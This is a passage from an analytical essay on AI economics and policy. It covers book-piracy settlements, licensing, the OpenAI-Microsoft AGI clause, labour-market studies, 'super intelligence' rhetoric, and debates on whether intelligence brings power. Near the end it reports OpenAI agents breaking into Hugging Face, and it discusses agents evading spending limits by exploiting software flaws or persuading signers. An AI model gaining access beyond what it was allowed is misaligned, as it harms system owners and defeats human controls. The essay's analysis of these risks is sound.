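The largest payment so far came from the pirated library. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of the *Bartz* case in July 2026. The settlement covers nearly half a million books, at about $3,000 each. It mainly shows what it can cost to take books from pirate sites, not the price of training on them, because Alsup had found the training itself fair.

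Some rights holders earn money by licensing their work to AI companies. In a brief supporting the authors and publishers suing OpenAI in New York, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, lists deals between OpenAI and the Associated Press, Amazon and the *New York Times*, Perplexity and Getty Images, and music companies and several AI firms. It argues that if developers can buy permission, copying without it deprives the owners of a sale.

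Chhabria had rejected an argument of this kind as circular. A critic who quotes a novel could also have paid for permission, so if the lost fee counted as harm, every use would cause harm and none would be fair. Copyright Alliance can reply that nobody sells licences to quote a sentence in a review, while licences to train are now a real business. That reply is reasonable for news archives and music catalogues, but weaker for the many writers who have never had an offer from a developer.

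Mills reads the Ross ruling as deciding the question in favor of copyright owners wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The ruling's own summary is narrower and rests on direct competition for a similar purpose. Judges hearing cases about chatbots will decide how far the court's reasoning extends.

The licences on the list went to news agencies, newspapers, picture libraries, publishers and record companies. Individual writers get a share only if their contracts give them one. Someone like Rosa would gain almost nothing from a general licence. If developers divided $1.5 billion equally among 10 trillion words, her 300 words would earn about 4.5 cents, less than it would cost to send her the money. A fund for open archives or public projects such as Wikipedia might be a more practical way to repay such people, though it wouldn't reward any of them individually.

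Daniel has no copyright claim, because copyright doesn't protect a click on the better of two answers. He sold his time, and his complaints about pay, changing instructions or disturbing material fall under employment law and contracts. Paying writers for books they say companies took without asking would do nothing for data workers, who complain that companies bought their work on poor terms.

### How much of the credit belongs to the machine?

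Silverman's complaint was right that a language model depends on its training data. But if it meant that a model can only repackage what people wrote, defenders of the word "intelligence" have a good answer in OpenAI's new proofs of October 2026.

Some ability also comes from practice without human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person by playing against itself, given only the rules. Developers now train language models partly by letting them attempt problems that a program can check, such as proofs and software. More of the credit for abilities gained this way belongs to the computing and the engineers who designed the training, and less to people who wrote examples.

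People learn from others too. A mathematician who proves a theorem learned algebra from teachers and textbooks, and we still consider her intelligent. So we can't conclude that a model isn't intelligent just because it was trained on other people's work.

But the comparison with people also supports some of the critics' claims. We thank and pay the mathematician's teachers, and her university pays for its library. Her success wouldn't justify a school paying its staff $2 an hour. The case for paying data workers better and protecting them from disturbing material is equally strong however capable the model is.

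Chhabria's point about scale also holds. A pupil becomes one writer among many and takes a lifetime to produce a shelf of books, while a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Surveys or sales data could show whether this reduces authors' income. The *Kadrey* plaintiffs lost partly because they had no such evidence.

Users also have a practical reason to know about the people whose work trained a model, because the model may share the limits of their judgement. If annotators unfamiliar with Japanese roads decided which marks are potholes, a road authority in Osaka should check a sample of the labels before it sends out repair crews. The authority can still do this if the system is called intelligent, but the word doesn't remind it that people labelled the data.

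## Effects on investment, jobs and policy

OpenAI defended its training in court by appealing to a field that tries to simulate human reasoning. It had to be more specific with Microsoft, its largest backer, and agree on what AGI was, because from 2019 to 2026 Microsoft stood to lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI built AGI.

### AGI in a contract

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, with $1 billion. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording from then on. OpenAI needed capital for computing power but thought that building a product would change its focus, so it offered to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse. OpenAI's board, whose first duty was to humanity and not to shareholders, would decide when OpenAI had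 reached AGI.

The definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter was too loose to settle whether AGI had arrived. OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early and keeping its best models to itself, and Microsoft could gain by denying that AGI had arrived. In 2023 they agreed on the profit test that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention, which required OpenAI's systems to be able to generate about $100 billion, the most its earliest investors were entitled to. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this test as required in addition to outperforming people.

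Microsoft's own plans help explain the $100 billion figure. The company had invested about $13 billion by early 2023 and was aiming for a return of $92 billion, most of that figure, according to planning documents reported in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). In practice, the profit condition meant that OpenAI could not be said to have reached AGI until it was able to pay off its backers. The condition was still open to dispute, because judging whether something is "able to generate" profits requires a forecast.

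OpenAI (2025) announced new terms in October 2025. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition of AGI hadn't changed, and two months later OpenAI (2026) published terms that no longer mentioned it.

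| | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | None |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
| Who decides whether AGI has arrived | OpenAI, then the panel | Nobody needs to |

The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the AGI clause. Greg Brockman confirmed this in September 2026, at the briefing where he welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". According to Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, he said the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler himself writes that AGI has become a marketing term.

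Five months earlier, Brockman's remark might have started a formal review by the panel, with exclusive rights and a stream of payments at stake. The two companies tied AGI to a definition that could be checked while each could lose money over it, and stopped when neither could. The timing doesn't show that OpenAI waited for the clause to be removed, since its new model was only ready in September.

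### Who has to account for the money

Microsoft booked $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, Prior (2026) reports in the *Foreign Policy Journal*. OpenAI brought in another $10 billion the next quarter, nearly 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). OpenAI has also agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, which would take about six years at that quarter's rate of spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres.

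Talk of AGI often accompanies these plans. At a White House press conference in January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle launched Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres. Masayoshi Son, who runs SoftBank, said at the event that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and that artificial superintelligence would follow.

Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender think such promises let companies avoid answering for what they spend. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they argue that a vague word makes a program that is only good at predicting words look able to do almost any work. Politicians and executives then offer it as a solution to problems that need other solutions. Hanna and Bender cite California's governor, who offered it as a remedy for traffic and homelessness, and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, who said AGI would solve climate change, so we needn't worry about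 the emissions from building it.

Schmidt's argument illustrates the paper's concern well. If a company promises to cut emissions by 20% by 2030, people can check in 2030, but a promise that AGI will deal with the problem has no date or measure, so nobody can say when it has failed. The rest of the paper's case is weaker. Language models now do far more than one thing, and a collection of executives' remarks can't show that investors would have held back without the word.

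Investors can justify spending on AI without relying on AGI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in early 2025 that it was nonsensical for companies to award themselves AGI milestones, and that the benchmark he cared about was economic growth of 10%. By October 2025, Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI had become a stake worth about $135 billion. Prices for a given level of ability keep falling, and models solve problems they couldn't solve a few months earlier. A firm that buys a coding assistant cares whether the code works, and demand from such customers is enough to justify a lot of computing power.

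This reply is good on ability, but the revenue figures need care. OpenAI pays Microsoft partly with money from its other investors, so the same bet on the future can appear as revenue in Microsoft's accounts. Prior adds that OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of June and that Microsoft doesn't disclose its profit on the business. If the four companies' $400 billion bought equipment that lasted five years, they would need to earn $80 billion a year above running costs to recover one year's spending.

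Many American states exempt data centres from sales tax. Investors risk their own money, but these states are spending public money, and their residents have nobody who can insist on a definition before signing, as Microsoft could.

### The Turing Trap

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that we could call a machine intelligent if a questioner couldn't tell its written answers from a person's. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks this kind of goal is bad for workers. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he distinguishes automation, in which a machine replaces a person at a task, from augmentation, which Jordan also contrasted with imitating people.

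His argument is about bargaining power. Suppose an insurer pays a claims handler $30 an hour. If a machine that matches her costs $5 an hour, she can't hold out for $30, because the insurer can do without her. If the machine works alongside her and doubles the number of claims she can settle, the insurer would lose twice as much work if she left, so she can ask for a raise. The trap is that workers who are no longer needed also lose political influence, which makes it harder for them to win a share of the new wealth through taxes and benefits.

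Brynjolfsson adds that imitating what people already do creates less value than making new things possible. If the ancient Greeks had automated every job they had, from herding to making pots, they would have had plenty of leisure and pottery but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of today's wealth comes from things nobody could do then.

He thinks researchers, managers and policymakers all have too much incentive to choose automation, though he doesn't oppose automation itself. Matching a person gives researchers a clear target, managers find it easier to put a machine into an existing job than to invent a new one, and American law taxes wages more heavily than most income from capital.

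Automation and augmentation aren't as distinct as the argument requires. Suppose 100 handlers at an insurer settle 1,000 claims a day. A tool that doubles their output would let 50 of them do the same work, so unless the insurer finds more claims to settle, half of them may lose their jobs, even though the tool was meant to help them. Automation can also help people other than those it replaces. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb make this point in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) with London taxi drivers, who spend years memorising the city's streets. Satellite navigation automated that skill, which hurt the taxi drivers but let thousands of other people drive for a living.

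The distinction does seem to matter over long periods. In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor and three colleagues compared the text of American patents from 1940 to 2018 with descriptions of jobs. Demand for workers fell where inventions resembled the tasks they already did, but it rose where inventions added to what an occupation could produce, and new kinds of work appeared there. This supports Brynjolfsson's view of what the two kinds of technology do, but the patents don't show what the inventors were aiming at.

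### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for the effect of language models in the records of ADP, America's largest payroll company, which cover millions of workers. They sorted occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. A November 2025 revision changed the figure to 16%. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, and pay hardly changed.

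Some employers may have had a few bad years, so the three economists compared workers within the same firm in the same month. If a struggling retailer cuts its programmers and its warehouse staff equally, the cuts cancel out. The decline among young workers remained, even when the economists left out technology companies.

They also used records of how people use Claude to sort exposed occupations by whether users mostly hand tasks over to the model or mostly work through them with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where use looked like automation, but not in those where it looked like augmentation. This is the closest the study comes to testing the Turing Trap, and the result matched Brynjolfsson's prediction.

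Other causes are still possible. Interest rates rose steeply from 2022, firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, and a change in American tax law made software developers more expensive to employ. Comparing workers within a firm doesn't control for a cause that affects its programmers more than its other staff.

Other studies had different results. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records. They found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out an average effect above 1%. Yale's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of American jobs was changing only slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT. But Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger found in *Generative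 AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025) that American firms that adopted generative AI hired fewer junior workers while continuing to employ senior staff.

These results are more compatible than they seem. People in their early twenties are a small part of a national job market, so hiring among them can fall with little effect on totals or on the average earnings of people who already have jobs. The Danish records also end earlier, in 2024, while the American payroll data run to mid-2025. All of this evidence predates the agents of 2026, which can do much longer pieces of work without help.

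### Whose goal is it?

These studies measure how exposed an occupation is to language models, regardless of the developers' goals. None of them separates the effects of trying to match people from those of ordinary cost-cutting. Employers have also cut wage bills with barcode scanners and cash machines, which were not designed to imitate a mind.

Customer service shows why helping workers and replacing them are hard to separate. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support agents at a software company. Agents who saw replies suggested by a language model resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and beginners gained much more. Another company could use the same kind of model to answer customers directly and employ fewer beginners. The developer's goal would be the same in both cases, but the employers would have chosen to use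 the model differently.

Customers' use of the models points the same way. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77% of the business traffic through Claude's programming interface, which companies use to build Claude into their own software, looked like automation, compared with about half of the conversations in its chat app. A company building a model into its software has more reason to hand over whole tasks than a person asking for help with an essay. These figures come from one company and measure the automation of tasks, which may not eliminate jobs.

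The goal could still matter earlier, by determining which tools employers can choose from. Andreas Haupt and Brynjolfsson address this in *AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game* (2025), which proposes "centaur evaluations", benchmarks that score a person and a model working together. The name comes from chess contests in which a person and a computer play as one side.

The change could reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A reads 90% of scans correctly on its own and model B reads 85%. A gives no explanation, so a radiologist using it reaches only 91%. B marks the part of the scan where its reading is uncertain, and a radiologist using it reaches 95%. Today's benchmarks would rank A first, but a centaur evaluation would rank B first, so developers who wanted a good score would have a reason to build more models like B.

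The evidence on real human-AI pairs is discouraging. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that, on average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone, though pairs did better at creating things than at making decisions. Haupt and Brynjolfsson could reply that hardly anyone had trained those models for teamwork. In chess, human-computer pairs beat computers for some years, but the programs eventually became so strong that a human partner had little to add. Scoring pairs will protect workers only in jobs where people still contribute something, and no benchmark can guarantee that.

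### "Super intelligence" as a government word

On 22 September 2026, Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that artificial intelligence was now "officially called super intelligence". He had earlier asked his followers on social media to choose between "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) reports that he objected to "artificial" because it "makes it sound fake". American government documents will use the new name, according to *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026). The leaders who spoke after him kept using "artificial intelligence", according to *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026).

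Researchers already use "superintelligence" only for AI far beyond the best people. If the word also covers spam filters, a rule about the dangerous case becomes harder to write. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed such a rule two months later. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up. An official who has adopted the new name could take this as a limit on all AI. The proposal also needs a scale to mark the steps, and researchers still disagree about whether one exists.

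In the same speech, Trump rejected international control of the technology and said that whoever masters it first wins, and that America was ahead of China. There is little reason to think the new name produced this policy, because his administration had set out to remove rules on AI in January 2025, long before he wanted to rename it. Hanna and Bender argue that promises of AGI had already helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take it out of the bill.

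António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had warned the same assembly about "killer robots" less than an hour before Trump spoke. Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, told Borenstein that one man had treated the issue like a science-fiction film and the other had treated it as a non-issue. He thought it would be more useful to debate which mechanisms give people control over powerful systems.

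### Does intelligence bring power?

The idea that the first country to master AI will win assumes that a more intelligent machine gives its owner, or itself, power over everyone else. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal over decades while people stayed in charge.

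In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as people thousands of years ago, but far more power because of their knowledge, tools and institutions. An AI system would likewise need more than intelligence to gain power. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect limits on what intelligence alone can achieve. They doubt that AI will greatly outdo trained people at forecasting elections or wars, which depend heavily on chance, or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

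Third, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until owners redesigned the buildings around them, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI. They think this gives people time to add controls. For example, a company can let a purchasing agent spend up to $500 and require a signature for anything more. As long as the limit holds, greater intelligence doesn't give the agent more power to misspend money.

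Opponents reply that a clever enough agent could get round the limit by finding a flaw in the payment software or persuading somebody to sign. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general argument in 2015. Intelligence gave humans power over other animals, so that the fate of gorillas now depends on what humans do, and machines more intelligent than us "could be very powerful relative to us". The writer Mike Brock objects in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026) that the comparison depicts helplessness but leaves out which abilities would produce it and how they would become power over people who resist. Cave's history of the belief that the clever are entitled to rule may explain why many people find the gorilla comparison convincing, but it doesn't show whether Bostrom is right.

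People can now fill in some of the missing steps, at least for computers. AI systems find many previously unknown security flaws, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, so cleverness can get a machine access that nobody meant to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that better controls would have stopped those agents, and that access to a company's servers is far from power over a country. The disagreement is now about the gap between that access and that power.

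In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects superintelligence soon, disputed the claim that AI spreads slowly. They argued that doctors, lawyers and programmers had taken up chatbots quickly, often without asking their institutions. That November, members of both camps wrote a joint article for *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until it can do nearly everything people can, and that it would no longer be normal after that. So they disagree more about whether such a system is coming soon than about what it could do.

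How much a lead in AI matters depends on whether AI develops like earlier technologies. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), found that countries rose by spreading a general technology through their whole economy, not by inventing it first. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead by training large numbers of ordinary engineers to use new machine tools. If AI works that way, a few months' lead in the best model matters much less than having schools and firms that know how to use an ordinary one. But engineers had to design each new generation of machine tools. If AI systems take over more of the work of building the next models, a short lead could widen.
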